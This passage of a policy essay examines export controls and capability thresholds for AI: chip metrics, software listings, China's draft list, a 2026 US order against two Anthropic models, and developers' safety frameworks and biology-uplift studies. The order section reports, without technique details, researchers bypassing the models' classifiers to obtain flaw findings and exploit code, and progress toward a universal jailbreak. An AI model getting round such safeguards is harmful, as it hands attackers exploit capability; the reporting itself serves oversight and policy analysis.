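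Suppose Nvidia had cut the same design into three equal chips. Each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800. But its area would also be a third of the original, so its density would still be 6.04, which would keep it in category 3A090.a. Because dividing a chip does not change its density, this measure works much better against splitting than MTOPS did. It would stop working at four equal chips, which would each have a TPP of 1,248, below the minimum of 1,600. A buyer would then need four times as many chips, with more wiring and more power lost in moving data between them.

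Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so it fell just outside both parts of the lower category. But its memory was faster than the H100's, and neither TPP nor density measures memory speed. The H20 was weak for training models but good for running them, because memory speed often matters more than processing speed when a trained model is answering users. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it still needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and in July the government said it would grant such licences.

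The thresholds can also restrict too much. One public comment answered in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) warned that companies unable to understand such complicated rules would hold back legitimate sales to be safe. The bureau simplified the calculations and excluded chips with a TPP below 4,800 that their makers do not design or market for data centres, such as many gaming chips. Two chips with the same performance can therefore be treated differently because they are meant for different customers.

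In January 2026 the bureau began reviewing applications to sell chips to China case by case, instead of presuming denial, if the chips had a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. This made memory bandwidth part of the rules, though as a condition for more lenient review.

None of this stopped Chinese companies from renting chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, deals with that by making the data centre the unit of analysis. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered, or with a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final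 Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "large" means a combined TPP of more than 12,000,000, equivalent to about 2,400 A800s. The rule also applies when a data centre takes on such customers after receiving the chips.

The bureau now counts data centres together if they share work over a network as one unified whole, which addresses the GAO's complaint of 26 years earlier. It had already done something similar in 2022, when it restricted exports for Chinese supercomputers. KPMG quotes its definition of a supercomputer, which depended on the collective capacity of a system within 41,600 cubic feet. A customer might still get around the limit by renting a little less than that amount of computing capacity from each of several unconnected operators. This would work poorly for training one large model but well for running many copies of a finished one.

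The new rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops, because the bureau considers them a smaller threat to national security. The bureau does not claim that their benefits justify the risk. To enforce the exemption, someone has to know what the rented chips are computing, and sellers failed to find out this kind of information about their customers in 1997.

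The rule also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Buyers with American parent companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. A university in São Paulo therefore now faces a restriction because of its location, even if it has never passed on a chip.

### Two attempts to list software

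Governments have found software harder to list than hardware. In 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, added an entry on "intrusion software" to stop companies from selling spyware to governments that used it against dissidents. They defined it as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections, and then to extract data, change data or make the device run outside instructions. The entry restricted the systems for creating, delivering and controlling intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the intrusion software itself.

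Security researchers also need to defeat a device's protections to show that it can be done. When the Commerce Department proposed an American version of the entry in May 2015, researchers objected that they might need a licence to send a foreign software company the details of a flaw in its own product. That year Hewlett-Packard withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Japan because it was unsure how the controls applied. Participants in the contest win prizes for revealing flaws so that manufacturers can fix them.

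The department dropped its proposal, and the United States asked the other members to change the entry. In December 2017 the members exempted technology that people exchange to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to cyber incidents. An attacker and a defender may use identical code, so a more precise technical description would not have separated them. The members therefore had to add an end-use test, based on the reason for the exchange, to an entry that described an item.

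In its second attempt, in January 2025, the bureau created entry 4E091 for the weights of AI models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, a type of threshold that some AI safety laws also use. The entry covered only closed models, whose developers do not publish the weights. Officials rarely weigh benefits when they write an entry, but here the bureau judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of publishing the weights of open models outweighed the risks.

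It also means that two models with the same capabilities could have been treated differently. A practical reason for this is that nobody can recall weights that are already public. But the exemption also covered models that developers might publish later, and the government still had a choice about those.

The bureau never enforced the entry. In May 2025 it announced that it was rescinding the wider regulation, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, but it did not formally remove the entry until the November 2026 rule. Listing weights is also different from controlling who may use a model. The R Street Institute, a think tank, objected on this point to a June 2026 order restricting two named Anthropic models, arguing that officials can count chips by serial number and visit the building where they are installed, but have no inventory to inspect when a model is offered over the internet. This objection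 is weaker against 4E091, because the weights of a closed model are stored on particular servers and few people can copy them.

### Defining a weapon by its purpose

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, defines what it bans by purpose rather than by a list. It treats every toxic chemical, and every ingredient for making one, as a chemical weapon unless someone intends it for a permitted purpose and the types and quantities are consistent with that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion.

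The convention does have lists, called schedules, but they are used for verification, to determine which chemicals governments must declare and which plants inspectors may routinely visit. An unlisted chemical can still be a weapon. Chlorine, which cities use to purify drinking water, is on no schedule, but international inspectors have concluded that it was used as a weapon in Syria. Novichok nerve agents were not on the schedules either when attackers used one in the English city of Salisbury in 2018. The attack still violated the convention, and member states added Novichoks to the strictest schedule the following year.

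The criterion covers new substances without a definition as broad as the one in the HALT Fentanyl Act, which also restricts harmless or useful relatives of fentanyl. But it is hard to apply because inspectors cannot see intentions, so the convention also refers to quantities. A few grams of nerve agent may be for testing an antidote, but several tonnes cannot be. Quantity is much less informative for software, because one copy can serve one user or a million.

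### China's draft list

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its export control list. CSET (2025), which translated an earlier version, explains that the list has one part for technologies nobody may export and a longer part for those it restricts. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the draft would ban, among other things, exports of the core technology of large models trained on the country's most sensitive data and of AI agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defence or core government work. The draft also covers ways of designing AI chips with stacked components.

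The draft defines some items by what went into them and others by whom they serve. *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) cites a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, saying that models trained on "important data", a less sensitive legal category, would face restrictions whatever their size. The American entry for model weights instead set a minimum amount of computation and did not consider what the data were. A threshold based on computation would miss a small model trained on military records, which could reveal secrets even if it were harmless as a hacking tool.

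The exemptions are broad. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the controls would exclude technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers, and that new open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft covers installing a model that contains restricted technology on computers abroad, but it doesn't cover foreigners' use of the model through a website, an app or a programming interface. Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, while the public could comment until 15 November. By late October, two leading developers, DeepSeek and MiniMax, had completed registration, according to the same post.

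The commerce ministry said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, including by systems that write and modify malicious software on their own. Exempting access over the internet serves that aim poorly. A criminal abroad could ask a restricted model for malicious code through its website, while a foreign hospital might be unable to run the same model on its own servers until the developer got a licence. The exemption is much better suited to keeping technology in China, because people who use a model through a website don't get its weights, and the company can still cut them off.

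## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: an export order against two named models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 by name, without setting any technical threshold. Anthropic, an American developer, had released the two AI models three days earlier and now needed a licence before any foreign national could use either. Within hours it switched both off for everyone. Officials were worried about one capability, finding and exploiting software flaws, but the order covered everything the models could do.

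### Project Glasswing

The worry began with an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that this model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic withheld it from the public but gave access to vetted defenders. These included large technology and security companies, such as Microsoft and CrowdStrike, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic expected similar models to spread before long and wanted defenders to fix as many flaws as they could first. It was judging each deployment of the model separately.

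In the May update to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious software flaws. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated serious. They confirmed that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were serious.

But maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. The project's benefit therefore depended on how fast people could write and install patches, and the number of flaws found overstates that benefit.

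On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other developers would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months.

### One model in two systems

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the launch on 9 June, calls them "two configurations" of one new model. The order therefore named two systems that contain the same model.

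The systems differ in their safeguards and their users. Fable 5 was for the general public. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, check its conversations for certain subjects, including cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. For Mythos 5, Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards and limited access to Glasswing partners. Anthropic said at the launch that more than 95 per cent of Fable 5 sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed essentially as well as Mythos 5.

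Anthropic tested the underlying model's hacking skills with the safeguards off.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproducing a known flaw from a description | 83.8% | 83.1% | 78.1% |
| Share of exploitation steps completed against Chrome's JavaScript engine | 78% | 69% | 40% |
| Building a working exploit for the Firefox browser's engine | 88.4% | 70.8% | 8.8% |

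The new model was only slightly better than Opus 4.8 at reproducing known flaws, but it was ten times as likely to build a working exploit in the Firefox test. "Finding and exploiting software flaws" is two capabilities, and whether Mythos 5 was unusually dangerous depends on which one is meant.

Anthropic published no scores for Fable 5 on these tests because its classifiers kept intervening. In the Chrome test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The company concluded that Fable 5 gave hackers nothing beyond what Opus 4.8 already offered, but that conclusion holds only as long as the safeguards work. Outside testers had not found a universal jailbreak (a method that gets past the safeguards across a wide range of tasks), but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a short trial.

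### From nationality to a list of names

A report by researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, set off the dispute. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code demonstrating an exploit. After the government learned of the report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the letter of 12 June.

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that the letter said officials feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Yet the licence requirement covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those who worked for Anthropic. Nationality is a poor guide to who will misuse a hacking tool. The order as written would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while shutting out a Canadian hospital's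 security team.

Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it could comply with the order only by cutting everyone off. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected to recalling a product used by "hundreds of millions of people" over one narrow jailbreak. Most of what these people lost had nothing to do with hacking. For example, Stripe, a payments company, had reported that Fable 5 rewrote part of a huge codebase in a day, a job that would have taken a team over two months.

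On 26 June Lutnick made an exception for Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that more than 100 American companies and government agencies could use it again, along with their foreign employees. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so the version without cybersecurity safeguards returned first while the safeguarded version remained unavailable. This makes more sense as a judgment about the deployment than about the system, because the government knew who the Mythos 5 users were. The government had also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecommunications company. Better safeguards on Fable 5 would not address that worry as a list of approved users does.

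Lutnick withdrew the whole order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

The withdrawal letter added conditions on the company itself. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments: to look for and deal with security risks, to work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement but set out no criteria for doing so and no way to appeal.

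### Whether the two models were unusually dangerous

Anthropic mainly argued that the marginal risk was small. It gave the tasks from Amazon's report to other models, and three of them, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but some outsiders agreed. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes Alex Stamos, Facebook's former head of security, as saying the findings did not appear unique to Anthropic's models. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, said they involved defensive work rather than mass exploitation.

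The government described the same report very differently. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the jailbreak gave access to a working "cyber weapon" and that Anthropic refused when officials asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said another part of the Commerce Department did such assessments.

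The order has a better justification than Sacks's description of the jailbreak. Other models could do what Amazon got Fable 5 to do, but no public model had the capabilities that Fable 5's safeguards blocked. Anyone who completely defeated the cybersecurity safeguards would have had Mythos 5, which built a working Firefox exploit in 88.4 per cent of attempts. On this view, the Amazon report was important evidence that the safeguards might fail, even if the particular flaws it exposed were trivial.

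The Amazon technique was doubtful evidence of danger. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past them still reaches nothing dangerous. It said the Amazon technique got only as far as these probably harmless requests. The British institute's progress towards a universal jailbreak was a stronger reason for concern, and Anthropic had disclosed that progress on launch day. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

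On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked the department whether the capability was unique to one developer or model, and whether officials had held all models to the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Without that comparison, it is impossible to tell whether an order that names two models is aimed at a capability or at a disliked company. The administration had already put Anthropic on a national security blacklist that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

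Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others have since begun drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. The first of its four proposed criteria is in effect marginal risk, or how much the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools, including weaker models. The others are how many kinds of attack the jailbreak helps with, how easily it can be turned into an attack, and how easily people can obtain it. The scale's unit is the individual jailbreak, so a trivial one need not lead to a judgment against the whole model.

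### What the shutdown cost defenders

Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order, and nearly 150 security leaders signed it. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the letter called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and said defenders needed such tools to fix flaws before adversaries found them.

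Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself. It does contain a tension, because if rival models can do the same work, attackers gain little from Fable 5, but defenders who lose it can also switch to a rival. Defenders who used Fable 5 may have lost even less, because its classifiers already sent most of their security questions to Opus 4.8, which stayed online throughout.

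The letter is more persuasive about Mythos 5, because exploits help defenders show which flaws are urgent, and the public models were much worse at building them. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the loss of access set back allied countries' cyber capabilities. But Anthropic had said its other models were unaffected, and if that included Mythos Preview, the partners who already had it kept most of what they needed. Korman pointed out that most defenders had never had access to Mythos.

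The signatories feared that developers would eventually remove useful capabilities to avoid a similar order. Moussouris said that any fix for the problem Amazon reported would make the model less useful to defenders. The new classifier partly supports her claim because it blocks more harmless requests, though Anthropic did not say how many more.

No public evidence has emerged that the shutdown prevented an attack. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a jailbreak that led to harm. But Fable 5 had then been public for only three days, and an attacker who never got access would leave no trace. The absence of known harm is therefore weak evidence about what would have happened in another 18 days of access.

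The order also has to be compared with an alternative. The dispute ended with a new classifier, which Anthropic might have built while Fable 5 stayed online. Compared with that, the shutdown added only whatever protection it gave during those 18 days. If Sacks is right that Anthropic refused to fix the problem, the government could not count on this alternative on 12 June, and the order deserves some credit for the fix. Anthropic says officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak and that their letter gave no details. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, and the case for the order depends heavily on which is right.

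### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department used a private notice known as an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department had often used such letters for chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but had never used one to cut off all foreign nationals.

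Under export law, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But when someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a prompt, the weights stay on a server, and the user receives only an answer. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that calling this exchange a release is a considerable stretch. In 2016 the bureau said that merely potential access to technology is not a release, since it doesn't reveal the technology.

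The bureau had taken a similar view of cloud software. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the bureau concluded that using software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests that its members thought the bureau lacked that power.

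Rozenshtein, who considers the legal basis at least plausible, distinguishes three things the government might be controlling.

- The weights fit export law best. But ordinary users never receive them, so the control would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, some of whom the company might need to fix the problem.
- Particular outputs could count as controlled technology if they contain information needed to build something already on a control list, such as certain hacking tools. This would reach dangerous answers and leave the rest alone.
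- Access to the running model covers every answer, harmless or not. The government would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the others.

The letter required a licence for the models themselves and treated access to them as a transfer. It didn't specify which controlled items the models' outputs could help someone build.

The department might argue that access amounts to a release because of distillation, in which a competitor asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused foreign developers of doing this. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of a program that computers run. Deemed-export rules exclude object code, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the source code. If that possibility does not make object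 code controlled technology, it is hard to see why distillation should make a chatbot's answers controlled technology.

Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order cancelled. The department withdrew it a week later. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, argues that the difficulty lies in the unit being regulated, because access to a capability crosses the border but the law was written for possession of a thing. China's draft export list avoids the problem by exempting online access.

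### Review before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a voluntary process for new models. As Reddy describes it in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, security agencies first build a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, and developers may then ask whether an unreleased model does well enough to be "covered". Developers can give officials access up to 30 days before release and agree with them on which "trusted partners" get the model early. The order expressly disclaims any licensing requirement.

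Developers soon had reason to treat the route as compulsory. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government, at the government's request. Lee (2026) wrote in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* that this answered the question of whether officials were singling out Anthropic. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that the administration completed the framework in early August but did not publish it. In October Lawfare, a legal publication, also described the arrangement as de facto licensing.

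Reviewing models before release has advantages over the June order. Officials can ask for a better classifier before customers depend on the model. A capability test also applies to any developer's model and still applies when the name changes. By October Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1, which it says matches or exceeds Mythos 5 on cybersecurity tests. An order against "Mythos 5" would have needed updating to cover the new model, just as a drug schedule that lists fentanyl variants one at a time needs updating for each new variant.

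But because the standard is secret, outsiders cannot check whether officials treat competitors alike, which is what the four members of Congress wanted to know. The test also measures only cyber capability. If officials weigh benefits at all, they must do it elsewhere in the process, where the public cannot see it either. The FDA, by contrast, publishes its guidance on weighing benefits against risks.

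Officials also have to choose the unit they test. Fable 5 scores the same as Mythos 5 if they test the bare weights, but about the same as Opus 4.8 if they test the system the public would use, with the classifiers on. Anthropic has agreed to give officials early access to both its models and their safeguards, so officials can run both tests, but they still have to decide which score determines whether a model is covered.

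## Capability thresholds in AI developers' safety frameworks

AI developers were testing their own models for dangerous capabilities before the US government built its classified cyber test. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that uses the capability as its unit of analysis. The company names an ability that could lead to catastrophe, sets a threshold at which it becomes dangerous, tests its models for it, and promises safeguards once a model reaches the threshold. All three frameworks cover biological weapons, a danger researchers have studied by testing people as well as models.

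### What the thresholds say

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, 2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with the potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic then keeps classifiers on the model, exempts some trusted users from them, pays people who find jailbreaks, and protects the weights from theft. The higher threshold is for new weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred specialists could use the model instead.

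OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two capability levels, High and Critical. In biology, a model is High if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires them during development. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "critical capability levels". Under wording the company adopted in September 2025, a model reaches the first level for biological weapons if its help to people with low to medium resources results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In April 2026 the company added "tracked" levels in some domains.

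All three thresholds describe what a person could do with the model, so a list of the information it contains cannot show whether it has reached one. Two of them also use a fixed baseline from the past. OpenAI's is the tools of 2021, and the baseline for Anthropic's higher threshold is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. If developers compared each model with last month's, every new one might add only a little, and no model would ever reach the threshold.

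Developers have often applied safeguards before they were sure that a model had reached a threshold. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached one. OpenAI used similar reasoning about software flaws in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever claims that a model is safe, whereas the court in the methylene chloride case put it on the regulator who wanted to restrict a use.

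### Where benefits enter

The thresholds are based only on harm. Anthropic considers benefits later, in a risk report it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, the report must state the risk that remains after safeguards. It must then explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the decision.

Anthropic thus judges harm by capability and benefit by model or group of models. That can produce the error in the worked example, where the total was +55 even though one part was worth −80. Most of a model's benefits may come from programming or office work, and those benefits could outweigh a biological risk that the company could have reduced without losing them. The policy also requires safeguards against the biological risk, which limits the problem, but it gives no method for measuring benefits.

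OpenAI requires safeguards for High models to sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, whatever the benefits. It may relax its requirements if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards, provided overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. Google DeepMind (2025) ends its assessment by explicitly deciding whether the risk is acceptable. A review of the latest version, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, objects that the company still relies on its own judgment, with little outside accountability.

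According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next capability level. In February 2026, it began separating what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it does not commit to doing the latter unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

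That is a real problem, but the same reasoning would let every company conclude that its own contribution is small. Anthropic has tried to guard against this by requiring itself to acknowledge large absolute risks in its reports, even when its own marginal contribution is limited. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors, must also approve the report.

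### From one model to its relatives

Developers release models too often to repeat every test on each one. Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together and to justify each grouping. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any it has analysed. OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, but it covers incremental updates and models distilled from larger ones only if their capabilities rise unexpectedly. It also requires OpenAI to reassess an existing model if the company changes how it offers that model, for example by publishing the weights.

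A general-purpose model that is weaker overall is probably also weaker at biology, so a result for the largest model in a family will usually cover the smaller ones. This inference is much less reliable for a small model that someone has trained further on biological data. The National Academies' method for flame retardants allowed a result for one chemical to be applied to its untested relatives only if the tested ones behaved alike. A developer could make the same check by fully testing a few models in each family.

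### Knowledge tests and laboratory trials

Models do very well on written tests of biology. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), by Götting, Medeiros and colleagues, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, many with images. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions matched to their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 per cent and beat 94 per cent of the experts.

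A test like this leaves out the user. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compares novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet. Both groups worked on eight sets of written or computer-based problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. The novices with AI were about four times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But the models working alone often did better than the novices using them, so the novices' answers did not reflect everything the models could do.

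The best evidence on physical work comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026 by the research organisation Active Site and its collaborators. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet with AI models. Between June and August 2025, the novices attempted five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. The investigators registered their plan in advance and assessed the results without knowing who was in which group.

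| Outcome | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row is four people out of 77 versus five out of 76. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a tenfold improvement for these novices and these models, but is compatible with anything from a modest reduction in the chance of success to more than a doubling.

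The written and laboratory results differ because someone taking a test receives a well-posed question, while a novice at the bench has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it to the model, tell good advice from bad, and carry out the advice by hand. A model can supply the knowledge a novice lacks and still leave them without the skills these steps require.

The trial more closely matches Anthropic's lower threshold, which concerns what people with basic training can do. It is also slow. The researchers published about six months after the last participants finished, and by then developers had released stronger models. Developers can run a written test in days, so it is useful as an early warning. A low score is fairly good evidence of safety, but a high score is weaker evidence of danger because it may overstate what a novice could achieve. Neither kind of study shows how much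 a model would help a trained biologist.

### The same skill in a vaccine laboratory

Even if the 1.4 figure is right, it would not show whether the capability is net harmful, because vaccine researchers also grow viruses and need to work out why a culture has failed. A model that helps a novice with this could help a student in an underfunded public health laboratory just as much. The harm might come from one user in many millions and be enormous, while the benefits are modest and spread across thousands of projects. Comparing the expected harm with the expected benefit requires guessing how many people want to cause a catastrophe and lack only the skill that the model supplies, which no test of the model can measure.

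The frameworks avoid having to calculate whether a capability is net beneficial by treating a threshold as a trigger for safeguards instead of a reason for a ban. Anthropic exempts trusted users from safeguards, so it can treat a vaccine laboratory differently from an anonymous stranger using the same model. It can no longer do this once someone publishes or steals the weights.

One way around that is to keep the knowledge out of the model itself. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered texts related to biological threats out of the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models did poorly on questions about the filtered subjects, even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of the kind of text that had been removed. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. But the models could still use dangerous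 information if a user or a search tool supplied it in the prompt.

Other results have been smaller. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Anthropic reported that filtering lowered a model's score on a test of harmful knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so filtering cut the model's advantage over guessing by 33 per cent. The model had little of this knowledge to begin with, so the result doesn't show how filtering would affect a much stronger model.

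"No loss in unrelated abilities" is also little reassurance to a vaccine researcher, whose work is closely related. Rathi and Radford studied this kind of loss in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) by trying to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for something dangerous, while keeping neighbouring subjects such as biology. For the same reduction in medical skill, deleting individual tokens preserved more useful ability than deleting whole documents. Their largest filtered model handled medical text as if it had been trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power.

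Evo 2, a model trained on genomes instead of ordinary text, is the clearest example of the drawbacks of filtering training data. Its developers left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, so the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect proteins in human viruses, which someone tracking a new variant might want to know. Other researchers later restored some of this ability by training the published model further. Filtering therefore deprived honest users of a useful tool without fully preventing skilled people from recovering it for harmful purposes.

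### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Many people inside these companies worry most about AI's ability to do AI research, because a model that speeds up this research could bring all the other dangers forward. OpenAI's High threshold, as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, is an impact "equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a highly performant mid-career research engineer" as an assistant. Anthropic's threshold is more demanding, and a company can reach it in two ways. Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company could "observe or expect" AI capabilities to progress at double the earlier rate, plausibly because of automated research and in a way that seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

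Anthropic defines doubling as twice the progress in a year, not twice the productivity of its staff. If models normally gain a factor of 3 from more computing power and a factor of 3 from better methods each year, the annual gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, they would make two years of progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9 = 81. Anthropic compares the rate of progress with both the expected rate and the fastest rate sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

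An evaluator has to compare a series of models with earlier series to assess this threshold, because it cannot be tested on a single model. The evaluator then has to work out how much of the change came from AI and how much from extra staff or chips. The word "expect" also extends the threshold to models that do not exist yet.

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. The company based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Five days earlier, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on access to the company's internal data. The study estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast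 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help with the research.

The two statements are compatible, since the threshold concerns capabilities in general and progress on well-specified tasks may be unusually fast. But outsiders can't check how consistent they are. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

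METR (2026) had earlier reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covered automated research, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR objected that the survey of how people used the model had too few respondents and overly coarse questions, and that the argument left out the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could do the whole job. If a company can treat a threshold as reached based on what it expects, it can act before the acceleration happens, which partly answers the second criticism.

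Under its policy, Anthropic classifies a model past this threshold as "highly capable" and must send any heavily redacted risk report that covers one to an outside reviewer. Anthropic also promises to delay development as needed if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. Without that lead, it makes no equally firm promise to delay.

### A limit based on perplexity

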